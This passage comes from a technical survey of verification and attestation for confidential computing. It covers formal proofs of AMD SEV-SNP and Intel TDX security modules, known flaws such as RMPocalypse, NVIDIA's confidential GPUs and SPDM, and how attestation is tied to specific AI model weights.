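Functional correctness means that each function produces the result its specification requires whenever the caller meets the function's precondition. In one of the paper's examples, a function that should generate a random key returns the constant 123. The function is memory-safe, but Verus rejects it because a constant is not random.

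The third property, secure information flow, prevents the code from leaking its secrets. For each variable, the proof records the set of values an observer would consider possible. A variable is secret if this set contains every value of its type, and public if the set contains only one. VeriSMo must not write a secret to memory that others can read, use it as a memory address, or compare it with another value, since the comparison could determine which instructions run next. If the code needs to release something derived from a secret, it must call a trusted function that marks the result as public.

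The work exposed a flaw that could have leaked one of the module's own keys. In an earlier version of the code, the following sequence was possible:

1. The guest operating system asks the module to share the page at guest address g with the hypervisor.
2. The hypervisor reassigns to g the physical page on which the module keeps its key.
3. The guest operating system asks the module to make g private again. The module validates the page and grants access to it.

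All levels of a VM use the same encryption key, so the guest operating system could now read the module's key in plaintext. The hardware would detect the swap only when the module next accessed its old address. Clearing the page before handing it over prevents the leak. AMD's own security module had the same flaw, which AMD fixed after Zhou and colleagues reported it in May 2023. COCONUT, the project that replaced AMD's module, reused much of its code and at first contained the flaw too.

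### Size, cost and limits

Excluding macros and libraries, VeriSMo has about 5,700 lines of executable code and 10,750 lines of specification and proof, or almost two for each line of code. The machine model adds 5,400 lines. Even so, the ratio is lower than in the Columbia proof for Arm's firmware, which is a different kind of program. Verus checks everything in about six minutes on a 32-core machine. A Linux guest ran almost as fast with VeriSMo as without it. A call into the module and back takes about 12 microseconds. Locking the kernel of a guest with 8 GB of memory takes 1.5 seconds but happens only once.

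VeriSMo is software inside the guest, and the proof does not cover any of AMD's own firmware. Zhou and colleagues took the effect of each instruction from AMD's manual. They also trust:

- the page table with which VeriSMo starts
- a cryptographic library that others had verified
- Verus and the Rust compiler
- 31 lines of unsafe Rust that perform hardware operations

The *VeriSMo* code repository lists a short assembly routine and an error handler as unverified. Asad and colleagues note that the security processor boots before the main cores, and a flaw in its firmware could compromise a guest even if the guest's own software has no bugs.

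The proof also does not cover the guest operating system or any AI software that runs on it. VeriSMo needs Microsoft's Hyper-V and a modified Linux guest because, when the paper appeared, mainstream Linux did not support the restricted interrupts VeriSMo relies on.

### A monitor for any processor

In *Towards a Formally Verified Security Monitor for VM-based Confidential Computing* (2023), Ozga, Hunt and colleagues at IBM set out to verify the software that isolates VMs from each other. Their monitor has roughly the same role as the TDX Module or Arm's RMM, but they want a proof that does not depend on one manufacturer's processor. They therefore state what any suitable processor must provide as eight axioms. For example, the processor must offer three levels of privilege, protect its boot code, keep both software and devices out of confidential memory, and be able to erase traces of earlier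 work from its caches. The processor's manufacturer must show separately that it satisfies the axioms.

The first version of the monitor runs on RISC-V. A VM starts normally and then calls the monitor to convert it into a confidential VM. The monitor moves it into confidential memory, measures it, and from then on controls every switch between the VM and the hypervisor. The axioms require secure boot and access to the secret behind the attestation key, but RISC-V did not yet have a ratified standard for either.

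Ozga and colleagues wrote the monitor in Rust. In their plan, engineers annotate functions with preconditions and postconditions, and the RefinedRust tool translates the code and annotations into Coq. Experts then prove in Coq that the translated code matches a formal model of the architecture and preserves its invariants. The result would still depend on the correctness of the translation and of the compiler that produces the machine code.

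The paper illustrates the method with the memory tracker, the part of the monitor that hands out confidential pages. Each page has a token, an object that the running program passes around, and a VM's page table may use a page only if it owns that page's token. Two VMs' page tables could therefore contain the same physical memory only if they owned the same token or owned different tokens for overlapping memory. Rust's ownership rules forbid the first case, and the second cannot happen if the boot code creates exactly one token per page and nothing creates more later.

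The October 2023 paper presents part of the model, a working monitor and an outline of the proof for this one component, but not a machine-checked proof. It leaves the model of the other components to future work, along with the Coq proofs that the boot code creates tokens that do not overlap and that the monitor's unsafe Rust touches only memory whose token it owns.

### Models of SEV and TDX memory protection

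Weerasena and colleagues, one of whom works at AMD, modelled AMD's published design in about 1,360 lines of Rosette, a language for symbolic execution. The model starts from the 2020 interface of the original SEV and adds features of later versions, including the reverse map table. It keeps tables of each guest's encryption key, lifecycle stage and memory pages, and represents the firmware commands that change them.

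A solver checked 23 properties in about 37 seconds. All 14 confidentiality properties hold (for instance, memory encrypted for one guest must not be decrypted with another guest's key), as do all seven integrity properties (such as the rule that a guest cannot skip a stage of its launch). One of the two availability properties also holds, that the hypervisor can always regain control. The other, that a guest which is ready to run eventually makes progress, was never guaranteed by SEV, and it fails because the hypervisor may refuse to run the guest.

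The model revealed no flaw in AMD's design, but this is weak evidence that there is none. For example, the published code tests page ownership by assigning a page to guest 42 and checking whether a guest with a different number owns it. The result follows almost directly from how the model stores owners. None of the 23 properties covers which machine answers a guest's request for a report, which is where the earlier symbolic analysis of SEV-SNP found failures.

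Work on Intel's memory protection has stayed closer to the code. TDX encrypts each confidential VM's memory with a separate key and refers to the key by a number. If two VMs shared a number, each could decrypt the other's memory. In 2024 Witharana, Chatterjee and Mishra, in *Verifying Memory Confidentiality and Integrity of Intel TDX Trusted Execution Environments*, derived six invariants from Intel's documents and code:

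- No two VMs use the same active key number.
- The module does not reassign a number while the old VM's plaintext is still in the processor's cache.
- Only confidential VMs use the numbers reserved for them.
- A VM does not run before the hardware has its key.
- Nothing reads private data that the hardware has identified as corrupted.
- After an integrity violation, the key number stays out of use until the module has torn down the VM.

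CBMC checked the TDX Module's C code, one interface function at a time, against assertions derived from the parts of the invariants that concern firmware. Other assertions covered buffer overflows, invalid pointers and arithmetic errors. The parts that concern hardware, including all of the fifth invariant, which the memory controller enforces, remain unchecked because Intel does not publish the hardware's design. For most of the functions, the analysis reached more than 77% of the lines.

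The main finding was that one of Intel's documents wrongly allowed a VM to go straight from receiving a key number to teardown, although memory pages might still be using that number. The code and Intel's architecture specification both required the VM to be blocked first.

### Intel's production firmware

Researchers in Munich and Taipei later worked with Intel to test how well existing tools work on the TDX Module. In *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026) prepared 418 verification tasks from unmodified production code for 22 interface functions. Many of the tasks check that a function rejects invalid or hostile input, which developers find hard to cover with tests.

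Six automatic verifiers solved 59% of the tasks between them, and three solved none. The main obstacle was the way firmware is written. For instance, it often treats the same bytes as several data types, which some tools cannot parse. The study took ten to twelve person-months.

Checking functions separately also misses errors that arise when the hypervisor calls them in the wrong order. To set up a VM, the hypervisor has to create it, configure its key, add control pages and initialise it, in that order. Huang (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Proofs*, reports that Intel and Princeton University verified eight such sequences, involving 25 functions. They proved what each function guarantees, then replaced its code with that guarantee when they checked the sequence. Without this substitution, the check for every sequence exceeded a two-hour time limit. Huang, who works at Intel, lists concurrency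 and multiple cores as future work and describes the verification of real firmware as "not a solved problem".

### Security reviews

AMD and Intel rely heavily on outside experts who read the code and try to break it. Google reviewed AMD's security processor in 2022. According to Witharana and colleagues, the reviewers tested a working SEV system, wrote security invariants by hand and used fuzzing. Google (2023) reviews the first version of Intel's TDX, and Intel later reviewed version 1.5 with Microsoft. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a further review of version 1.5 by Google and Intel.

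| Review | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 | AMD's security processor | Critical vulnerabilities |
| Google, 2023 | TDX 1.0 | 81 possible lines of attack, 10 confirmed security issues |
| Microsoft and Intel | TDX 1.5 | 29 possible lines of attack, 6 confirmed vulnerabilities |
| Google and Intel, 2026 | TDX 1.5 | 5 vulnerabilities, one of which gave the hypervisor full control of a guest |

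The reviews have found far more serious flaws than the formal models of SEV and TDX have. Reviewers can follow a suspicion through several components, while a verification tool checks only the properties someone has written down. But a review cannot show that no flaws remain. Microsoft had already examined TDX 1.5 when Google's team found a way to take over a guest in a production release. Intel has fixed all five vulnerabilities, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

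Reviews also take a lot of labour, and the code keeps growing. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification on Intel TDX Module* (Lee, 2026) reports that the latest review took five Google researchers six months. Swidowski and colleagues count 34,862 lines added to the TDX Module since version 1.0, about eight times the length of the Arm prototype that the Columbia team verified. They used language models to help find bugs and navigate the specifications. Their review excluded leaks through memory access patterns. It also excluded MCHECK, the program that checks the platform's configuration, because they did not have its source code.

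### RMPocalypse

In October 2025, *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors set up the reverse map table. The security processor fills in the table when the machine initialises SEV-SNP, and other hardware controls must keep the main processor cores away from the table while this happens. These controls were incomplete, so a malicious hypervisor could influence part of the table's initial contents. Schlüter and Shinde used this to break confidentiality and integrity and to fake attestation. Their website (*RMPocalypse*, 2025) lists every generation of processors with SEV-SNP as affected. AMD has released fixes (The Hacker News, 2025).

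None of the existing proofs would have excluded the flaw. VeriSMo's proof shows that the machine stays in a valid state if it starts in one. If Ψ₀ is the state in which VeriSMo begins, the theorem has the form:

if I(Ψ₀), then I(Ψ) for every later state Ψ

A corrupted table can make I(Ψ₀) false, in which case the theorem is still true but does not apply. Weerasena and colleagues assume that a trusted cloud provider has initialised the security processor correctly, although SEV-SNP is meant to protect guests from the provider's software. The symbolic analysis of SEV-SNP omits the reverse map table.

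To exclude the flaw, a proof would have to establish I(Ψ₀) whatever the main cores do during initialisation. Verifying the security processor's firmware would not be enough if the proof assumed that the hardware kept those cores from interfering. Schlüter and Shinde attribute the flaw to a complex interaction between several hardware components and access controls, so the model would need to include those too. Even a proof of the firmware alone would have required writing down the assumption about the hardware, and AMD's engineers could then have tested it on a chip.

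*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) and *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) both describe flaws that let an attacker change how the chip routes the security processor's memory accesses. Firmware that follows its specification exactly can still fail if its reads and writes go to the wrong place.

A flaw of this kind also undermines a remote user's evidence that a verified module is running. An attacker who can fake attestation on an unpatched machine can present VeriSMo's measurement without running VeriSMo. The user's best protection is to require patched firmware. The attestation key depends on the firmware version, so a machine with old firmware cannot sign as a patched one unless the attacker has also extracted the chip's root secret.

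## Confidential GPUs and their attestation reports (from 2023)

SEV-SNP and TDX protect a VM's processor state and memory, but a large language model does most of its computing on a graphics processor (GPU), a separate device with its own memory. A confidential VM normally treats devices as untrusted. This works for a disk or a network card, because the VM can encrypt data before handing it over. But a GPU has to compute on the data, so the model's weights and the user's prompt must be in its memory as plaintext. They also travel there over PCIe, a connection that the server's operator can tap. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) cites earlier experiments in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by intercepting unencrypted memory and PCIe traffic.

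Researchers proposed confidential GPUs before any manufacturer sold one. Graviton, a 2018 design, modified the GPU's command processor, but NVIDIA's chips are proprietary, so the researchers could test it only in emulation. The hardware of other AI accelerators was easier to change, and in 2023 another team published confidential-computing extensions for Graphcore's IPU. NVIDIA, which controls its own silicon and firmware, built the first commercial confidential GPU, the Hopper-generation H100. Its Blackwell generation also supports confidential computing, with some additions.

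### NVIDIA's design

This protection also requires a server processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV. NVIDIA recommends SEV-SNP because it also protects the integrity of memory. The hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to a confidential VM, and NVIDIA's driver inside the VM sets up the protection.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the attacks that the design should withstand, including attacks by host software, rollback to old software, replayed data, and basic physical attacks such as attaching a device that records PCIe traffic. The list excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, where the data is in plaintext. According to NVIDIA (2025), one Blackwell model, the RTX PRO 6000, uses external memory chips and encrypts the traffic to them.

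A confidential GPU starts roughly as follows:

1. The operator switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU.
2. A small processor on the GPU, the Foundation Security Processor, starts from read-only code, which checks NVIDIA's signature on the rest of that processor's firmware.
3. The driver hands over firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor checks the signature on the first part of this firmware, and the first part checks the second.
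4. The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and closes the host's usual routes to it.
5. The driver and the GSP agree on encryption keys.
6. A verifier checks the GPU's attestation report.
7. The verifier or the user marks the GPU as ready. Until then, the driver accepts no GPU programs.

Step 4 limits what the operator can do. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read and change a GPU's control registers and memory through windows in the host's address space. In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks access to the protected region and to most registers. The GPU also gives the server's remote-management controller only basic health information and disables its debugging port. It turns off its performance counters because their values could reveal what a program is doing. When the VM shuts down, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host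 regains access to it.

### Encrypted staging buffers

The keys in step 5 come from the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets hardware components authenticate one another and set up an encrypted session. The driver and the GSP use a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, the GSP picks b and sends gᵇ, and both can then compute the same value:

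(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ

An eavesdropper who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ cannot feasibly compute it. The two sides turn the shared value into a master secret and derive 44 separate keys from that:

| Part of the GPU | What it does | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Receives the driver's commands and reports memory faults | 6 |
| SEC2, a security processor | Checks signed commands, decrypts data and wipes memory | 6 |
| Eight copy engines | Move bulk data in and out | 32 |

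Each copy engine has four keys, one for each direction of transfer in the kernel and one for each direction in user programs.

The VM's own memory is off limits to the GPU, so the two exchange data through staging buffers, which NVIDIA also calls bounce buffers. These are areas of ordinary memory that the VM, the GPU and the hypervisor can all read. In NVIDIA's account, a prompt travels like this:

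1. Software in the VM encrypts the prompt and computes an authentication tag, which is a form of MAC.
2. It writes the ciphertext and the tag to a staging buffer.
3. A copy engine fetches both, checks the tag, and decrypts the prompt into the protected region.
4. The GPU runs the model. If a program that uses protected memory tries to reach memory outside the region, the hardware stops it.
5. A copy engine encrypts the answer under a different key and writes it to a staging buffer, where the VM collects and decrypts it.

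The encryption method, AES-GCM, also takes a counter i that increases with every message. For a key k and plaintext p, it produces a ciphertext c and a tag t:

(c, t) = encrypt(k, i, p)

The receiver keeps its own counter and ignores any value the sender supplies. If the operator records message 7 and resends it when the GPU's counter is at 12, the GPU checks the tag with i = 12, the check fails, and the GPU rejects the message. The counter also makes two copies of the same prompt look different on the link.

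A newer standard, TDISP, would let the GPU read the VM's memory directly over a hardware-encrypted link. Blackwell GPUs have the circuits for it, but the processor, firmware and operating system must support it too. Linux added its first support for encrypting PCIe links in version 6.19, in February 2026. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver of that period still used staging buffers for both GPU generations.

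### Several GPUs in one VM

Large models need more memory than one GPU has, so several GPUs have to exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. On Hopper servers, Protected PCIe mode assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one VM. This mode encrypts only the PCIe traffic. Data on NVLink travels in plaintext for speed, so users have to trust the operator not to tap those connections. The mode also cannot replace its encryption keys while the VM is running. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with full access to the host could collect ciphertext and try to break the key, and advises users to restart the VM to get new keys.

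Blackwell encrypts NVLink as well. In August 2025 NVIDIA's software still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM, but by June 2026 Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, could test eight with encrypted NVLink. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1–3% for well-configured inference, 30–40% for unmodified serving software and 10–13% for training in the usual 16-bit format. (Both work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures.)

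### Checking a GPU, step by step

During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU's fuses. When the GPU boots, it combines its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive an attestation key:

attestation key = derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

As on AMD's chips, the key therefore changes if that firmware does.

The verifier is usually a program inside the confidential VM. Gu and colleagues intercepted the functions it calls and reconstructed the procedure:

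1. The verifier collects five certificates, which form this chain: NVIDIA's root → GPU model → provisioner → device identity key → attestation key. The GPU supplies the last two certificates and the driver supplies the other three.
2. It replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own.
3. It checks each signature in the chain and asks an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
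4. It requests the attestation report and checks the signature with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records, each of which gives a format, a size and the hash of one component. A further block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board.
5. It uses these versions to download reference integrity manifests from NVIDIA. These are signed files that list the allowed measurements, and they have a certificate chain of their own, which the verifier checks against a second local root certificate.
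6. It compares the report with the manifests.

With mᵢ for the measurement in record i and Aᵢ for the set of values that the manifests allow there, the last step requires:

for every i: mᵢ ∈ Aᵢ

If one value does not match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

A verifier can instead send the report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which does the comparison and returns a signed token. In RFC 9334's terms, NVIDIA is then the Endorser, the Reference Value Provider and the Verifier. With local verification, NVIDIA still has the first two roles.

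A remote user still has to get the GPU's attestation result from a VM they have no reason to trust yet. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a report by a security company, describes a working setup on Google Cloud with Intel TDX and an H100. The user sends a nonce, and the VM returns a TDX quote containing the nonce and a hash of the server's TLS certificate. After checking the quote, the user connects to the server that presents that certificate and asks it to attest the GPU. The server generates a second nonce, obtains the GPU's report, and gives the user NVIDIA's token. The user checks the token against a policy and only then uploads the workload.

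CENSUS had to link the two attestations by hand because Intel's service for checking a VM and its GPU together did not work on Google Cloud at the time. The user chose the nonce for the VM's attestation, but the server chose the one for the GPU's, so the user relies on the measured software in the VM to request a fresh report from the same GPU that will run the model. If that software is malicious, a valid token from NVIDIA gives little assurance about where the user's data will go.

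### What the report covers

The GPU's report describes the device and the firmware that controls it:

| Question | Answer in the GPU's report |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine NVIDIA GPU? | Yes, through the certificate chain |
| Which firmware is it running? | Hashes of the VBIOS and of the firmware that the driver loaded |
| How is it configured? | Hashes that cover settings, including fuses |
| Is it in developer mode? | Yes, and attestation fails if it is |
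| Which driver is in use? | The version only |
| Which model, GPU programs, inputs and outputs is it handling? | Nothing |

Developer mode switches the performance counters back on but keeps the encryption, so it looks much like full confidential mode to an application. The driver treats a GPU in developer mode as ready from the start, so only attestation protects a user from this weaker mode. CENSUS found that the attestation report does not include the ready state.

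The driver entry in the GPU's report does not prove that the driver is unmodified. The GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads, but it cannot measure the driver's own code, which runs on the CPU. A modified driver could load the correct firmware, give the correct version number and leak the session keys to the operator, and the GPU's report would be the same. Evidence about the driver has to come from the VM. One way to provide it is to put the driver on a disk image whose hash is part of the VM's launch measurement, and use a Linux feature such as dm-verity to check the disk's contents as the VM reads them.

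The confidential VM is part of the GPU's trusted computing base because it has full authority to configure the GPU and its memory contains the session keys. Anyone who breaks TDX or SEV-SNP can access the GPU's traffic without attacking the GPU. Later physical attacks on server memory exploited this dependence.

Weights and GPU programs reach the protected region through the copy engines after the GPU has booted, so the 64 records do not change when a server replaces one model with another, or with a program that isn't a language model. A user who wants evidence about the model has to get it from measured software in the VM.

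### An outside examination of the H100

NVIDIA has published overviews and patents but no full specification of this system. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to work out how it behaves and whether it protects all the data that crosses PCIe. They assigned one H100 to a confidential VM on an AMD server with SEV-SNP. They added code to the two open-source drivers to record each exchange with the GPU. The CUDA software, through which applications use the GPU, is closed, so they substituted a modified encryption library and watched the calls to it. They then compared their observations with the descriptions in the patents.

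The first test was of the firewall. A program on the host read the GPU's 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and the remaining 1,042 reads, or 0.02%, still returned a non-zero value.

The firewall evidently hides almost all the registers, although a zero could mean that a register is hidden, empty or non-existent. The scan tested only reading, not writing. NVIDIA does not document most of its registers, so Gu and colleagues could not determine whether the 1,042 readable positions reveal anything sensitive. They called on NVIDIA to explain what these registers do and why the host needs them.

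They then examined six paths by which data travels between the VM and the GPU:

| Path | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Commands from the driver to the GSP | Leak confirmed: the contents are encrypted but information about the queue is not | Possible weakness: the host might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Possible low-risk leak through timing | No problem found |
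| Reports of memory faults | Possible low-risk leak: the host can see when a fault occurs | No problem found |
| Unified memory, which moves pages between VM and GPU automatically | Leak confirmed: some queue information is visible | Possible weakness, which signatures on the commands limit |
| Commands to wipe GPU memory | Leak confirmed: the host can read the commands | Possible weakness: the host might alter the signal that a task is complete |
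| CUDA operations | Unknown | Unknown |

The confirmed leaks reveal information about the GPU's activity. Gu and colleagues do not report recovering a prompt, an answer or a model's weights, but an operator could still learn something from the type and timing of the driver's commands. To test for timing leaks, Gu and colleagues recorded all 4,394 memory transfers through the GSP over one VM's lifetime. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer might be able to tell large transfers from small ones. Gu and colleagues recommended encrypting the queue information and making the timing less revealing.

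NVIDIA added confidential mode to software it had written for a trusted host. Each path had its own data format and needed its own protection, and some details went unprotected.

The "unknown" verdict covers the path that matters most to users, since CUDA operations carry the prompts, the weights and the GPU programs. Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA software fetch the right kinds of keys and call encryption functions, but they could only infer how it used them. Asad and Grunseid's performance tests add some evidence. While copying 8.25 GiB from a Blackwell GPU to the VM, they counted 17,505 decryption calls, which processed 8.44 GiB in total. This is what one would expect if the software encrypts all the bulk data, but it does not show whether the accompanying commands and launch settings have the same protection.

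Gu and colleagues disclosed their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper reports no response from the company. It does mention that newer drivers improve on earlier ones by reserving two keys for wiping memory, instead of using a key that also served other purposes. The software was not yet using one of the new keys, and they speculate that NVIDIA may intend it for encrypting the commands that the host can currently read.

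### Formal analyses of SPDM

The SPDM session protects every other exchange between driver and GPU, because all 44 keys come from it. Intel, Google, Dell and other companies also use SPDM, and it is the part of NVIDIA's design that researchers have analysed most thoroughly.

SPDM can authenticate a device in three ways: with certificates, with public keys that the parties already know, or with a secret key that both received in advance. In the certificate mode, the main exchange has four messages. With the requester's messages marked R and the responder's D, and n₁ and n₂ for nonces, it looks like this in simplified form:

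R: n₁, gᵃ

D: n₂, gᵇ, signature over the messages so far, MAC

R: MAC over the messages so far

D: MAC over the messages so far

The signature identifies the device to the requester, and the MACs show that both sides computed the same keys. The requester signs only if the responder requires it, so by default the responder cannot identify the requester.

In *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, Cremers, Dax and Naska (2023) built the first formal models of the three modes, for version 1.2.1 of the standard. They used Tamarin, the prover that Paradžik and colleagues applied to SEV-SNP. The full protocol was too complex to analyse at once, so they split it into four models and proved the main security properties for each mode separately.

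Separate proofs do not rule out attacks that mix the modes, because the modes share keys and other state. In logical terms, for a security property φ and two modes A and B:

A satisfies φ and B satisfies φ does not imply that A and B together satisfy φ

In *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024), the same researchers combined everything in a single model with 71 rules, compared with 22 to 41 in each earlier model. They expected to prove the combination secure, but Tamarin found an attack that crosses from one mode into another and completely breaks authentication in the mode that uses a pre-shared secret key. Without knowing the key, someone who controls the connection could impersonate a device that holds it.

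Cremers and colleagues confirmed the attack on the standard's official reference implementation. The DMTF, the industry body that maintains SPDM, registered the vulnerability with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. Cremers and colleagues then proposed a fix and proved that, with it, all modes provide authentication even when an attacker mixes them. The standard and the reference implementation now include the fix.

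The flaw probably does not affect the session between NVIDIA's driver and its GPUs. The attack is against the mode that depends on pre-shared keys, and the key derivation in the driver that CENSUS examined does not use them. However, CENSUS was not testing for this flaw, and outsiders cannot inspect the GPU's side of the protocol to see which modes its firmware accepts.

The proof of the corrected standard is good evidence that the handshake's design is sound. It has the usual limits of a symbolic proof, and it doesn't cover what NVIDIA added to the standard. Those additions include the way NVIDIA derives its 44 keys, the staging buffers and the queue information that Gu and colleagues found exposed.

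### Proofs of NVIDIA's code

NVIDIA has used formal methods on firmware. AdaCore's vendor paper *NVIDIA* (2023) describes a joint project to implement the responder's side of SPDM for NVIDIA-designed microcontrollers and processors. AdaCore sells tools for SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada suited to mathematical proof. NVIDIA wanted strong assurance for the SPDM code because others can believe the measurements a device reports about itself only if the device is free of bugs.

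The engineers described SPDM's message formats and the order of its messages in about 3,000 lines of a specialised language. A tool turned this description into 135,000 lines of SPARK code, and a second tool proved that the code cannot:

- read or write outside a buffer
- overflow an integer
- follow a null pointer
- read a message field that is absent from the message at hand

This result is useful because code that parses messages from an untrusted host often contains such errors. The compiled protocol code took up less than 35 KB, small enough for a microcontroller. AdaCore also mentions proofs of functional properties in "several critical components" but does not say what the properties are.

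The proof leaves open whether the code does its job. A responder could satisfy every item on the list and still report the hash of the wrong firmware. AdaCore's project also implemented part of SPDM 1.1, while Cremers and colleagues analysed version 1.2. To combine the two results, someone would have to implement the corrected version and prove that the code refines the protocol model:

SPDM code ⊑ corrected SPDM model, which provides authentication

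In its February 2023 paper, AdaCore says that NVIDIA will integrate the library into its firmware, but does not specify which products or name any confidential GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that formal verification and immutability together provide the foundation for a root of trust, the component on which all later checks depend, but they do not cite a proof or state a theorem. There appears to be no published proof that the firmware of an H100 or a Blackwell GPU isolates a user's data or reports its measurements correctly.

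### The limits of outside verification

Outsiders cannot supply such a proof. The proofs and checks of Arm's firmware and the TDX Module all depended on access to source code, and NVIDIA publishes the source of its kernel driver and some attestation tools but not of the GPU's firmware. It is also unclear which part of the chip handles attestation. A talk by NVIDIA staff attributed it to the Foundation Security Processor, while the company's patents attribute it to SEC2, and Gu and colleagues could not establish which is right for the H100.

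Some of the firmware reaches users as binary files included with the driver. Moat and Serval showed that researchers can prove properties of binaries, so analysing these files may be possible in principle. But researchers would have to write the specification themselves and assume that the read-only boot code, the copy engines and the firewall behave correctly. Foreshadow and RMPocalypse both broke systems by exploiting similar assumptions about hardware.

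The GPU's closed-source firmware also weakens the comparison with reference values. Outsiders can't rebuild the firmware to compute the expected measurements, so they can only rely on the manifest for the correct hash. Even if NVIDIA commissioned a full proof and published the theorem, outsiders could not check without the source code that the theorem was about the firmware whose hash appears in the report.

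## Tying the evidence to a particular model (from 2024)

A GPU's attestation report stays the same when the server loads a different model, so evidence about the model has to come from the confidential VM. Since 2024, several companies and research groups have designed AI services that try to provide this evidence. Usually, a program in the VM checks the GPU and the model's files before the service accepts a prompt, and the VM's own report shows that this program is present. The hardware never signs a statement about the weights, so the user infers which model is running from the fact that the program would have rejected any other.

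### From a weight file to a signed report

The weights of a large model usually fill several files. Suppose a model has three of them, w₁, w₂ and w₃. The builder can link them to the attestation report in four steps:

1. Hash each file, so that hᵢ = H(wᵢ), and write the three hashes into a list called a manifest.
2. Put the manifest in a container, a package that also holds the server software and a small loader program. The container has its own digest, c.
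3. Name c in the VM's configuration as the only container that may run. The VM's measurement m covers this configuration.
4. Publish m as the reference value. The processor includes m in every report it signs for this VM.

When the VM starts, the loader fetches the weight files from ordinary storage, hashes them, and compares the results with the manifest. It starts the server only if all three match.

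If the operator changes one weight in w₂ from 0.25 to 0.26, the hash of the file no longer equals h₂, so the loader stops and the user gets no service. The attestation report does not show the change, because m stays the same.

The operator could also edit the manifest so that the loader accepts the new file. In that case the change spreads upward:

new w₂ → new h₂ in the manifest → new c → new m

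The user's client finds that m differs from the reference value and refuses to send the prompt. Removing the comparison from the loader has the same result, since the loader is part of the container too. A user who sees the right measurement and gets an answer can therefore conclude:

if m = m_ref and the server is running, then H(wᵢ) = hᵢ for every i

The hardware supports only the first condition. The conclusion also depends on the loader being correct, which someone has to establish by reading its code. For example, a flawed loader might hash a file on the operator's disk and let the server read the same file again later. The operator could then supply the right bytes the first time and different ones the second. To prevent this, the loader has to copy the file into protected memory before hashing it, or the VM has to check each block every time it reads it.

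The service in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* follows this pattern with an openly available model, Qwen3-32B, on an H100. Its loader also checks the model's configuration file and its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. The program that checks the GPU rejects any GPU that is not in production confidential mode.

Users of this service never see the GPU's report. The attested program checks it for them, whereas the user in CENSUS's setup received NVIDIA's token and applied a policy to it. Delegating the check keeps the client simple, but users can't require newer GPU firmware than the service does. The check also happens at startup, so it would not detect a certificate that NVIDIA revoked a week later.

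### What the chain misses

If the attested program has no manifest and downloads whatever files it finds at a given address, the measurement m is the same for every model. Even with a manifest, a service can end up running something other than what the manifest lists.

One way is to load an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular task. In the most common type, the server computes

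W′ = W + BA

where W is a large matrix from the checked files, and B and A are much smaller matrices from the adapter. The original files still match the manifest, but the answers come from W′. If the attested server accepts adapters while it is running, the operator can change the model after every check has passed. The builder has to disable this feature in the measured configuration or make the server check adapters as well.

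Some servers can replace all of a model's weights on request. SGLang, the software that NEAR AI used to serve models, has a route that does this, and Miller explains that the route can turn incoming data into running code. An administrator is supposed to protect the route with a password, but NEAR AI's configuration did not set one. Only a proxy blocked outside access to SGLang's administrative routes, and in November 2026 a flaw in the proxy let an attacker reach one of them.

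According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. From there the attacker also reached an internal system and downloaded the account details of about 100 users. NEAR AI publishes its code and deployment configurations so that anyone can verify what is running, and the company teemoon had been reviewing them. Miller reports that teemoon noticed the missing password in August but overlooked the flaw in the proxy and didn't notice that one of the routes could run code.

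Attestation can also miss settings that are loaded after the hardware takes its measurement. Meta's Private Processing uses SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs to let WhatsApp users apply AI to their encrypted messages, for example to summarise them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of the system before its launch. The VM read a file of environment variables after the hardware had measured the VM. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library into a program as it starts. A malicious insider at Meta could have named a library that copied every message to another server, and the attestation would still have succeeded.

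The auditors found a similar problem in the tables that describe a VM's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, and the measurement did not cover them. A malicious hypervisor could have listed fake devices with permission to read the VM's memory. Meta now restricts what environment variables can contain. A new bootloader also checks the tables, so tampering with them changes the measurement.

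An operator can also change a model's answers by altering the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. If the server gets these instructions at runtime, neither the manifest nor the measurement reveals the change.

### Binding a test score to a model

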